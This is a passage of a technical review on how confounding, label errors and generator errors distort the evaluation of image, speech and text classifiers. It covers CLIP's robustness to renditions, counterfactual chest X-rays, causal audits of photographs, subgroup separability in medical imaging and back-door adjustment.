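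The original test sets would have understated the effect because some of the images counted as renditions were photographs, which CLIP could recognise without having trained on drawings. The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests but 17.8% on the cleaned ones, while the model trained with 13 million renditions scored about 40% on both. Cleaning increased the measured difference from 18.5 to 23.0 points. The photographs had caused a statistical bias that made the model trained only on natural images look more robust to a change of style than it was.

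Someone who wants to sort sketches can rely on CLIP's measured accuracy on them, whether CLIP learned from sketches or from photographs. That accuracy is misleading only as evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar style, because CLIP had already seen sketches in training. The model trained without renditions provides that evidence. Its accuracy of 17.8% shows that it recognises some renditions, but far fewer than CLIP's original scores suggested.

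The two CLIP experiments also show why a small drop in performance is weaker evidence than a large one. When researchers remove a suspected confounder and little changes, they have ruled out only what they removed. The 2023 experiment ruled out the closest matches, but other renditions, which were the real explanation, remained in the data. When a controlled replacement causes a large change, as in 2024, the evidence that the suspected confounder matters is much stronger, although images that differ in style may also differ in subject or captions. Neither result depends on knowing every other possible cause, but the researchers had to think of drawings before they could test them.

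### Comparing models with different training data

The expected 14% on sketches came from a trend among networks trained on ImageNet. A model's distance above such a trend is its effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues measured on ImageNet-v2. With x as the accuracy on the standard test, the formulas for the shifted test are

predicted accuracy = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

effective robustness = actual accuracy − predicted accuracy

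Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the trend is close to a straight line. Expit converts the result back into an accuracy. The constants w and b come from fitting the trend to a group of baseline models. For the CLIP model without the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch, effective robustness was 44.8 − 14, or about 31 points.

The measure adjusts for the tendency of generally better models to do better on every test, but it assumes that the standard test measures general ability equally well for all models. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this assumption can fail when the models learned from different data. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, another collection of captioned images, and used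 ImageNet-v2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC.

Each group looked better when the standard test came from the other group's training data. A model does relatively badly on a standard test that differs from its own training data. This lowers its predicted score on the shifted test, so its actual score there looks impressive. Collecting more images for the same standard test would not solve this problem.

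Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both standard tests at once, using accuracies x and y:

predicted accuracy = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

They tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) or on mixtures of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the only standard test, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind. With both standard tests, the average was 0.6 points, and the typical error of the predictions fell from 2.2 points to about 1. They report that CLIP's apparent gains over ImageNet models also shrink under the new measure.

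CLIP may still be as good at recognising drawings as people thought. A standard test taken from LAION probably contains some drawings, so adjusting for accuracy on it removes part of the benefit of having learned from them. The adjusted measure shows whether a model does better than expected from its training data, which is useful for judging a training method but less useful for choosing a model.

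Renditions in the training data also do not explain all of CLIP's results. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-v2, which consist mostly of photographs, CLIP models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on LAION's full mixture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues calculated effective robustness with ImageNet as the only standard test, so any advantage over ImageNet-trained networks on these photographs may come partly from that choice.

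## Generated, simulated and edited inputs as interventions

Retraining on altered data shows what a learning method picks up from a confounded dataset. To find out how a trained classifier uses a nuisance variable, researchers can change the test inputs instead. Ideally, they would compare the classifier's outputs on X-rays of the same patient as a man and as a woman. Only one of those X-rays can be taken, but an image generator can simulate the other.

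### Redrawing patients

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to test classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The generator infers from each X-ray the details that the patient's recorded attributes (sex, age, race, lung size and effusion) do not explain. It keeps these details, changes the sex and age, and redraws the image. This gives 16 versions per patient, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90.

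The classifier gives every version a probability of effusion. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and its risk is the average loss over all patients. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the ordinary risk, calculated on the original images, with several new measures, including these:

- **Counterfactual marginal risk:** average the 16 probabilities for each patient, then calculate the loss of that average.
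- **Interventional expected risk:** calculate the loss for each of the 16 versions, then average the losses.
- **Flip rate:** the share of versions whose yes-or-no diagnosis differs from the diagnosis for the original image.

Suppose a patient has an effusion, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 when the patient looks male and 0.1 when the patient looks female. Marginal risk averages the probabilities to 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. Interventional risk averages the separate losses, 0.11 and 2.30, to get 1.20. Interventional risk therefore penalises the classifier more heavily for changing its answer, while marginal risk is the same as if the classifier had been uncertain and given 0.5 both times.

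To create a known bias, Ibrahim and colleagues deleted about 95% of the men with effusion and 95% of the women without it from the training data, so being female strongly predicted the disease. They used two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC:

| Training and test data | Ordinary risk, baseline | Ordinary risk, sex-biased | Interventional risk, baseline | Interventional risk, sex-biased |
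|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, CheXpert | 0.444 | 0.443 | 0.594 | 0.699 |
| MIMIC, MIMIC | 0.335 | 0.384 | 0.536 | 0.581 |
| CheXpert, MIMIC | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.549 | 0.597 |

In the first row, interventional risk rises by 0.105 while ordinary risk stays the same, which looks like a bias that only the generated images reveal. In the other two rows, both risks rise by about the same amount.

The unchanged ordinary risk in the first row is also surprising. Effusion was equally common among men and women in that test set, so a classifier that relied on sex should have done worse, as the scanner reader did on the balanced test set. The sex-biased classifier's slightly better calibration may have offset this harm. Its probabilities differed from the actual frequency of effusion by an average of 0.017, instead of 0.030.

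The baseline's interventional risk of 0.594 may be too low. Ibrahim and colleagues made other biased classifiers by adding a fixed amount to the baseline's log-odds of effusion for women. Interventional risk was 0.724 when they added 0.5 and 0.771 when they added 1. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the log-odds, so if nothing else changed, each equal step should add at least as much risk as the step before. The second step added 0.047, so the first should have added at most that much, which puts the baseline at 0.677 or higher. The reported figures are averages over three runs, and the runs may have differed in other ways. With a baseline of 0.677, the biased training would have raised interventional risk by only about 0.02. The figures for the other two rows don't have this problem.

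Interventional risk ranked the classifiers somewhat more reliably than ordinary risk. The first setting included nine comparisons between a classifier and one with a stronger bias of the same kind. On average, interventional risk was higher for the more biased classifier in 8.7 of them, while ordinary risk was higher in 6.3.

The flip rate has the practical advantage of requiring no diagnoses. For classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC, it was 14.3% for the baseline, 15.8% with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. Most of the flips therefore occurred even without the added bias.

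### What the generated average estimates

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose using generated images to measure a classifier's average prediction for a subgroup, such as women. The usual method averages the predictions for the real women in the test set, whereas theirs generates an image of every patient as a woman and averages the predictions for all of these images. They state that this gives an unbiased estimate of the average for real women if the generator's causal model is correct.

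An estimate from generated inputs can be more precise than the usual one. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and only 100 of 2,000 patients belong to the subgroup, the standard error of the usual estimate is 0.03. Using all 2,000 patients reduces it to about 0.007, not counting any random variation the generator adds.

But the two averages generally estimate different quantities. Let z be the subgroup, c a patient's other attributes, and m(z, c) the classifier's average prediction for patients with both. Then

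average over real members of the subgroup = Σ P(c | z) · m(z, c)

average over everyone redrawn as a member = Σ P(c) · m(z, c)

A classifier's average prediction for a real subgroup can differ from its average when the whole test set is redrawn as that subgroup. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the other attributes have the same distribution in the subgroup as in the whole test set. Suppose half the patients are women, and 30% of the women and 70% of the men have an effusion. A classifier that ignores sex predicts 0.8 for every patient with an effusion and 0.2 for every patient without one. Its average prediction is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for the real women, but 0.50 when every patient is redrawn as a woman, because half of all the patients have an effusion.

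A hospital needs the first average to predict how many of its female patients the classifier will flag. Testing whether the classifier responds to sex requires comparing the second average with the average for everyone redrawn as a man, which is also 0.50. The first average has a confounding bias of −0.12 if it is used to answer that second question.

Balancing effusion between the sexes, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in two of their three settings, removes this difference but not all others. Their generator treats lung size as a separate attribute and keeps it fixed, so an image of a man edited to show a woman keeps the man's lung size, although women's lungs are smaller on average.

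Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, show how far the two kinds of measurement can diverge. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then edited the apparent sex of the people in the test images. One training method, which rewards a classifier for giving the same answer before and after such an edit, reduced the flip rate from 10.3% to 2.5%. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted blond hair grew from 47 to 51 percentage points.

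Jung and colleagues explain that some features, such as hair length, are correlated with sex in the photographs but are not caused by the facial features that the editor changes. The editor does not change hair, so a classifier can use hair length and still make the same prediction after every edit. A low flip rate is therefore evidence only about the features that the editor changed. Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier's predictions never change when sex is edited, the remaining difference between the groups is limited by how strongly those predictions depend on features like hair length.

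### Errors from the generator

Setting sex independently of disease removes confounding between them, but the result depends on how accurately the generator edits the images. Suppose a classifier detects effusions perfectly and ignores sex. If changing the sex also adds or removes the signs of an effusion in 15% of images, the classifier will have a flip rate of 15% and appear to depend on sex. Edits that fail to change the sex can have the opposite effect, making a classifier appear less dependent on sex than it is. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), edits of sex on one set of chest X-rays took effect in only 77% of cases. A classifier that relied entirely on sex would have flipped on about 77% of those images, not all of them.

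Both errors are statistical bias, because a better generator would reduce them. Researchers usually look for them with three checks from *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023). Redrawing an image without changing any attribute should return the original image, and so should changing an attribute and then changing it back. An edit should also produce the requested attribute.

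*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator gets a perfect score on the first two checks if it always returns the original image. The third check is harder to measure without bias, because researchers rarely have anything better than another classifier to judge whether an edit worked.

Ibrahim and colleagues' generator follows a design from *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models* (Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas, 2024). In that paper's test on MIMIC, edits of sex almost always worked. After edits of age, the estimated age differed from the requested age by about 12 years. Part of this error came from the program that estimated age, which was off by about 8 years even when the generator had changed only the patient's sex.

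Editing one attribute of an image can also change others. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a newer generator and checked its images with separate classifiers. When the generator changed a patient's apparent sex, the classifiers detected the new sex in 96.4% of images but the original effusion status in only 80.7%. Some of these mismatches may be classifier error. Conversely, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that a common editing method shifted patients' apparent race and sex when it changed a disease finding.

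People can screen out the worst edits. Jung and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each edited face and kept 230 of 720 images from one collection and 144 of 632 from another. The remaining images are more trustworthy, but they may no longer represent the original collection, since some kinds of faces are probably harder to edit.

Redrawing each image with its own sex and age would be a useful control for Ibrahim and colleagues' results. The difference between interventional and ordinary risk splits into two parts:

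interventional risk − ordinary risk = (unchanged redraw − ordinary risk) + (interventional risk − unchanged redraw)

The first bracket is the effect of redrawing alone, and the second is the effect of changing sex and age, including any errors specific to those changes. For the CheXpert baseline, the total difference is 0.150, larger than the 0.105 attributed to biased training. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report the control, so it is unclear how much of the 0.150 reflects the classifier's dependence on sex and age.

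Comparing several classifiers on edits from one generator gives stronger evidence than a single score. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong associations between effusion and X-ray beam direction. When the generator changed the apparent direction, the flip rate was 11% for the classifier trained without the association and 47% for the one trained with the strongest. Their AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not clearly reflect this difference. Generator error may explain much of the 11%, but it can't easily explain the rise. The generator could still exaggerate the rise if it draws the marks of beam direction more strongly than they appear in real X-rays.

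The generator's training data can also reintroduce confounding. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like most of its kind, assumes no unobserved confounders, and that real data probably violate this assumption. If older patients more often have pacemakers but nobody recorded them, a generator may learn to add a pacemaker whenever it makes a patient look older.

### Causal audits of photographs

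A camera records many of the settings that affect a photograph, so researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of an intervention without generating new images. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, WACV 2026) starts from a causal diagram of how an image forms. In dim light, for example, a photographer may use a longer exposure, a wider aperture and a higher sensitivity (ISO). These choices cause motion blur, a narrow range of focus and grainy noise, so the distortions tend to appear together.

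The aim is to find how a classifier's accuracy would change if every photograph had been taken with a different value of one setting. Simply comparing photographs with high and low ISO would mix the effect of ISO with the effect of darkness. Suppose half the photographs are dark, and that 90% of the dark ones and 10% of the bright ones have a high ISO. A classifier has these accuracies:

| Light | Low ISO | High ISO |
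|---|---|---|
| Bright | 80% | 75% |
| Dark | 60% | 55% |

Its accuracy is 78% on all the low-ISO photographs and 57% on all the high-ISO ones, a difference of 21 points. But a higher ISO lowers accuracy by only 5 points in either kind of light. The other 16 points are confounding bias. Drenkow and colleagues' method removes this bias by comparing photographs with the same values of the confounders:

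average causal effect = average over w of [μ(w, new value) − μ(w, old value)]

Here w stands for the variables that must be held fixed according to the diagram, and μ is a model's estimate of accuracy for given values of w and the setting.

To check the estimates, Drenkow and colleagues simulated ten kinds of imaging conditions. Each applied five distortions to ImageNet photographs, with random causal links between the distortions, so one could make another more or less severe. They estimated each distortion's effect from 50,000 images, then calculated the true effect by setting that distortion themselves and producing new images. For three networks, the average error was between 0.76 and 0.91 points. The largest errors were nearly 3 points, in cases where the true effect was 11 to 13 points.

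The effects differed greatly from those in the usual robustness tests, which apply one distortion at a time. These are the true changes in accuracy when a distortion goes from absent to mild, alone and in one of the simulated conditions, as Drenkow and colleagues report in their preprint:

| Network | Impulse noise alone | Impulse noise with other distortions | Contrast change alone | Contrast change with other distortions |
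|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | −12.4 | −12.5 | −7.2 | −22.5 |
| ResNet50 | −29.1 | −12.4 | −14.1 | −27.2 |
| Swin-B | −10.8 | −9.9 | −7.0 | −17.1 |

For ResNet50, impulse noise (random black and white dots) matters twice as much as contrast in the isolated tests, but contrast matters more than twice as much as noise in the simulated condition. One reason for such differences is that noise can do less additional harm to an image that is already hard to recognise. Another is that changing one distortion also changes any others that depend on it. The isolated tests are correct interventions, but they measure each distortion's effect only on images that have no other distortions.

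The method depends on the diagram. When the researchers deleted four of its arrows at random, the average error rose by about 0.4 points, and by up to 1.6 points in one of the simulated conditions. Adding arrows made almost no difference, plausibly because a missing arrow can cause the analysis to ignore a confounder, while an extra one often just leads to an unnecessary adjustment. However, the researchers always recorded the five distortions without error and never left one out of the data. They used simulations because public collections of photographs rarely include the camera settings, so it is not yet known how well the audits work on real photographs.

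### Silence in synthetic speech

Some clues are simple enough to edit directly. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, study programs that distinguish synthetic speech from recordings of real people. In ASVspoof 2019, a widely used benchmark, real and synthetic recordings differ in how much silence comes before and after the speech. This difference comes from how the recordings were prepared and has little to do with whether a voice is synthetic.

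Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the test recordings, which leaves the sound of the voice unchanged. They compared detectors trained with different kinds of augmentation. For one detector, they altered the training recordings only with artificial noise. For another, they used a wider range of alterations, including cutting away silence. They measured a detection cost that combines missed fakes and false alarms, with a threshold fixed on the unedited recordings. The costs after editing follow from the relative changes that they report:

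| Training | Unedited | Silence after fakes only | Silence after all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Wider alterations | 0.203 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

On the unedited benchmark, the noise-only detector appears about 50 times better than the other detector. After the researchers added silence to every recording, the two did about equally well. This is good evidence that the noise-only detector depended on silence, although part of the change may come from a threshold that no longer suited its scores.

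Rubio and colleagues emphasise a more dramatic result, in which adding silence before the fake recordings raised the noise-only detector's cost by more than 60 times its original value. But the cost rose from only 0.004 to about 0.26, which was lower than the other detector's 0.30. The added silence may also have pushed the speech out of the detectors' input. They analyse about four seconds of sound, so if they take the first four seconds, four seconds of added silence would remove nearly all of the speech. Adding the silence at the end avoids this problem.

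The effect of filtering out low frequencies is harder to interpret. Every detector performed worse when the researchers filtered all the recordings, probably because those frequencies contain real signs of synthesis. A drop in performance after an edit is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the legitimate cues intact.

The researchers also used ASVspoof 2021 to separate shortcuts from acoustic mismatch, such as the effect of a telephone line on a detector trained on clean recordings. The ASVspoof organisers had sent recordings through various telephone and internet codecs (methods of compressing sound). Under GSM, a telephone codec, the cost rose by 81% for the noise-only detector and 68% for the detector with wider training. Rubio and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance shared by all detectors indicates acoustic mismatch, while a drop concentrated in some of them indicates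 a shortcut.

That rule works only if the detectors do not share the shortcut. If they had all learned to rely on a clue that a codec removes, that codec would make them all worse. The comparison is also uneven, because the wider training already included simulated codecs. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical detectors with and without an association between codec and label in the training data, then run the same recordings through each codec.

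## Medical images with one group's diagnoses mislabelled

Ibrahim and colleagues' generated X-rays changed patients' apparent sex and age but kept the diagnoses. Researchers can also keep the images and corrupt one group's diagnoses. Real datasets contain such errors when, for example, doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) summarise three earlier papers on how such datasets affect classifiers. They argue that the harm depends on subgroup separability, which is how accurately a classifier can recognise a patient's group from the image.

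### One rule or two

Let x be an image, y the diagnosis and a the patient's group. The probability of a diagnosis given the image is a weighted average over the groups:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The first factor is the probability of the diagnosis for that image within one group. The second, which represents separability, is the probability that the image comes from that group. If the image shows which group the patient belongs to, the second factor is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the others, so a classifier can learn a separate rule for each. If the image contains no information about the group, the second factor is the group's share of the patients, and the classifier applies the same blended rule to everyone.

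Suppose two groups are equally large, the disease looks the same in both, and a random 25% of the positive cases in group 1 are relabelled as negative. For an image with an original disease probability of 0.60, the probability of a positive label in group 1 falls to 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. If the groups are perfectly separable, an accurate classifier learns this lower probability and, at the usual threshold of 0.5, classifies the image as healthy in group 1 only. If the groups are not separable at all, it learns the average of 0.45 and 0.60, or 0.525, and still detects the disease in both groups. An image with an original probability of 0.90 stays above the threshold in either case.

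Mislabelling at this rate therefore changes the answer only for borderline images. If the groups are perfectly separable, these are group 1 images with original probabilities between 0.50 and 0.67. If the groups are not separable at all, they are images from either group with original probabilities between 0.50 and 0.57. Group 1 is then harmed less than under perfect separability, but comparing the groups would not reveal the harm because it affects both equally.

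Jones and Glocker call separability a "statistical property", meaning a feature of how images and groups are distributed. Separability is not a statistical bias in the sense used here, because it is not an error in an estimate.

### Eleven comparisons

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) measured separability for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute by training classifiers to predict the attribute. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays.

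For each pair, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training cases as negative. Depending on the pair, the group was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin. They trained ten disease classifiers on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all twenty on original labels. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from the training labels, not from an error in the test.

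Below a separability of 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above it, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability increased, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was the MIMIC X-rays grouped by sex, where men also did significantly worse. Jones and colleagues suggest that learning separate rules left the classifier with fewer examples for each. When they varied the share of wrong labels, the order of the datasets mostly stayed the same.

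They also froze each trained network and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Among networks trained on wrong labels, the more information the images contained about the group, the more the network contained. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relation between the two.

The same labelling error can thus make a classifier look robust in one dataset and fragile in another. But the lack of a significant loss below 0.9 doesn't prove that there was no loss, and the datasets differed in much more than separability:

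| Dataset | Images | Separability | Test images, approx. | Positive cases in the mislabelled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.64–0.81 | 84 | 19–30% |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.72–0.80 | 1,000 | 12–27% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | 0.89 | 1,600 | 10% |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.92–0.98 | 38,000 | 91–94% |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.93–0.99 | 55,000 | 63–75% |

The PAPILA test set has about 55 images of women, of which about ten show disease. One changed prediction moves women's accuracy by almost two percentage points, so variation between training runs could easily hide a modest loss. PAPILA classifiers did better on average after the mislabelling, though not significantly.

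Accuracy also barely reflects missed diagnoses when few patients are ill. If mislabelling makes a classifier miss an additional 10% of the women with disease, accuracy for women falls by 1.2 points in HAM10000, where 11.6% of them are positive cases, and by 9.1 points in CheXpert, where 91.2% are. All the pairs above 0.9 are chest X-rays with many positive cases, and none of the pairs below it are. The comparison across datasets is therefore confounded, and the 0.9 boundary may reflect disease frequency and test size as much as separability.

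### The same test within one dataset

In a follow-up study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms. They trained classifiers to distinguish dense from non-dense breast tissue. They defined some groups by the scanner's manufacturer, which a classifier could recognise perfectly (AUC of 1.00). For comparison, they also assigned images at random to three groups, which a classifier could not tell apart (AUC of 0.50).

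In one group at a time, they took the less dense of the two "dense" categories and relabelled 30% of its patients as non-dense. They then set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set, a separate set of images for making such choices. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that contained the same errors as the training data. These are the shares of truly dense images that the classifiers detected in the mislabelled group:

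| Mislabelled group | Share of all images | Trained on correct labels | Mislabelled, correct validation labels | Mislabelled, wrong validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, the random group lost less than one point, while the two small manufacturers lost 13 to 17 points. This comparison is better evidence that separability matters because the task and images were the same. Group size probably doesn't explain the random group's small loss, since a smaller random group would have added even fewer wrong labels to the shared rule.

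Part of the loss for Fujifilm comes from using the same threshold for every group. The share of Fujifilm's non-dense images that the classifier flagged also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013, so a lower threshold for Fujifilm would probably recover some of the missed cases.

With wrong validation labels, low separability no longer prevented losses. All three random groups lost about nine points, and detection in the Hologic group fell to 0.518. This happened because about 23,000 of the roughly 119,000 images labelled non-dense after the mislabelling are really dense. A threshold that flags 10% of the 119,000 can flag at most 11,900 images, or about half of the mislabelled ones. Since the mislabelled images are a random sample of Hologic images from the less dense "dense" category, the classifier must also miss about half of the other Hologic images in that category.

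Most of Hologic's drop therefore comes from the choice of threshold. An evaluator whose validation labels were wrong would find the classifier fragile, although with correct labels they would find it robust to the training errors (0.898). Mismeasured labels caused the wrong threshold, so checking the validation labels would fix it without collecting more mammograms.

### Three ways in which groups can differ

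Wrong labels are only one reason why a classifier may treat groups differently. Jones and colleagues, in the "No Fair Lunch" paper that the primer also condenses, distinguish three causal sources of dataset bias. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, express them as formulas, with Z for the true disease, Y for its recorded label and X_Z for the features that the disease causes in the image:

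| Source | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | P(X_Z given Z): how the disease looks | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease |
| Prevalence disparity | P(Z): how common the disease is | Unequal access to dermatologists changes which patients enter a skin dataset |
| Annotation disparity | P(Y given Z): how the disease is labelled | A language model labels X-rays from written reports and misreads more of the Spanish ones |

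By the definitions used here, a prevalence disparity can cause confounding bias, because it makes the diagnosis correlate with the group. An annotation disparity is measurement error, so its effect on a test score is statistical bias. A presentation disparity need not cause either bias. The disease may be harder to recognise in one group, and a lower score for that group is then correct.

Different sources of bias also need different remedies. The 2024 study blurred, deleted or mislabelled half of one group's positive training images, then tried a training method that discourages a network from retaining information about the group. On unbiased test data, the method helped the affected group after blurring when separability was high, but it helped little after deletion or mislabelling.

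Even a useful correction of this kind would look harmful when tested on a random split of a biased dataset. The researchers prove that when training and test data have the same distribution, if removing group information takes away something an ordinary classifier would use, it also takes away something useful for predicting the test labels. The proof assumes that an ordinary classifier uses all the relevant information and nothing else, which may not be true when training data are scarce.

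### The "no fair lunch" argument

It would be convenient to have a metric that identified the source of a bias from the data. The argument that this is impossible without causal assumptions goes as follows:

1. A fair classifier is one that performs best in a setting without the unfair causal links.
2. No classifier performs best in every possible setting.
3. For any dataset, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well.
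4. Those models can disagree about what the fair setting looks like, and so about which classifier or metric is appropriate.

The first premise is a definition, and the second comes from the "no free lunch" theorems that inspired the argument's name. The argument depends mainly on the third. Suppose that 15% of men and 15% of women have a large shadow on their chest X-ray, and another 5% of each have a faint one. The records label every man with a shadow as ill, but only the women with large shadows. Doctors may be missing the milder form of the disease in women (an annotation disparity), or faint shadows may be harmless in women (a presentation disparity). The images and labels would be exactly the same in either case.

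Now compare two classifiers, both of which are always right about men. The table gives their accuracy on women:

| Classifier | By the recorded labels | If doctors miss mild disease in women | If faint shadows are harmless in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags faint shadows in everyone | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Flags faint shadows only in men | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Only the first classifier shows a gap between the sexes when both are scored against the recorded labels. But if doctors miss mild disease in women, the first classifier is perfect and the second misses a quarter of the women who are ill. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show whether doctors miss these cases.

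The example shows that choosing between the explanations requires knowledge from outside the dataset, but such knowledge may be available. If radiologists already know that the disease looks the same in both sexes, they can rule out the second explanation, and the records do reveal mislabelling. Jones and colleagues accept that a standard set of metrics may be possible in fields where datasets share a known causal structure.

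### A dispute about underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers wrongly reported "no finding" more often for some groups of ill patients. In the MIMIC dataset, these included women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The classifiers wrongly reported disease less often in the same groups, which the researchers took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than random noise.

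Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences in prevalence would also move the two error rates in opposite directions. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in three racial groups are labelled "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. With one threshold for everyone, a classifier will tend to give younger women that label more often, including some who are ill.

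Their other objection is that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, a classifier that copied their diagnoses could show no gap, and one that correctly detected the missed cases would appear to make mistakes, as in the shadow example. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain the bias they were studying. The reply shows that the measured gaps cannot establish why the groups differed, but it does not show that the classifiers were fair.

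### Evidence that could settle the cause

In the shadow example, giving a random sample of women with faint shadows a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, would distinguish the two explanations. Studies of real datasets have used weaker versions of this check. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC reports that a program had labelled "no finding". The label was right for only 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the classifiers also performed poorly.

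With about 600 reports for each sex, the standard error of the difference between the sexes is nearly three points, so a gap of five points could have gone unnoticed. The radiologist also saw only the reports, not the X-rays, so the check can show that a program misread a report, but not that a doctor overlooked the disease and wrote a normal report.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the predictions with deaths in hospital and lengths of stay, which don't depend on the labelling program. This comparison requires another causal assumption, that patients with the same true chance of a normal X-ray have the same outcomes whatever their group. That assumption is doubtful for age, because older patients may stay longer for other reasons.

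Better labels can also reveal a real difference between groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studies programs that outline tumours. Using gold-standard labels, it found that younger patients' tumours were 66% larger by volume and more variable in size, a difference that correcting poor outlines would not remove.

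Where no clean labels exist, an audit can look for training labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses these contradictions to estimate how common label errors are and which direction they go in. Its correction then reduces the disparities if the user has correctly identified which group has the cleaner labels.

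## Confounders that are measured badly or not at all

Most of the methods described so far need a record of the suspected confounder for every case. Records contain mistakes, and sometimes nobody has recorded the variable at all. Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta worked on this problem for text classifiers between 2016 and 2018.

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, give the example of a program that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Suppose 90% of the women in the training data smoke, but only 50% of the men. The program will learn to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. If researchers then use it on a group in which only 10% of the women smoke, those words will lead to wrong predictions. Landeiro and Culotta call it a confounding shift when the relation between the confounder (here, gender) and the label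 differs between the training and test data.

### Back-door adjustment

Their remedy is a formula from causal inference called back-door adjustment:

adjusted P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here x is the text, y is the label, z is the confounder, and the sum runs over the values of z. The researchers train the classifier with gender as an extra input. For a new person whose gender they don't know, they calculate one prediction as if the person were a woman and one as if the person were a man, then average the two, weighted by the shares of women and men in the training data. An ordinary classifier in effect uses P(z | x) in place of P(z), so the gender it infers from the text influences its prediction.

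The formula is not enough on its own when the input already reveals the confounder. In the two-scanner collection, the scanner's marks and the recorded scanner always agree, so the training data can't show how much weight each should get in predicting disease. Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which would determine the split in this example. If both inputs take the values −1 and +1, the penalty divides the weight equally, and the marks' odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. That is weaker than the 4 to 1 from the signs of disease, so the classifier's prediction matches the signs of disease when the two clues conflict. If the recorded scanner takes the values −10 and +10 instead, the marks keep only about 1% of the weight. Landeiro and Culotta's stronger version of the adjustment uses a value of 10.

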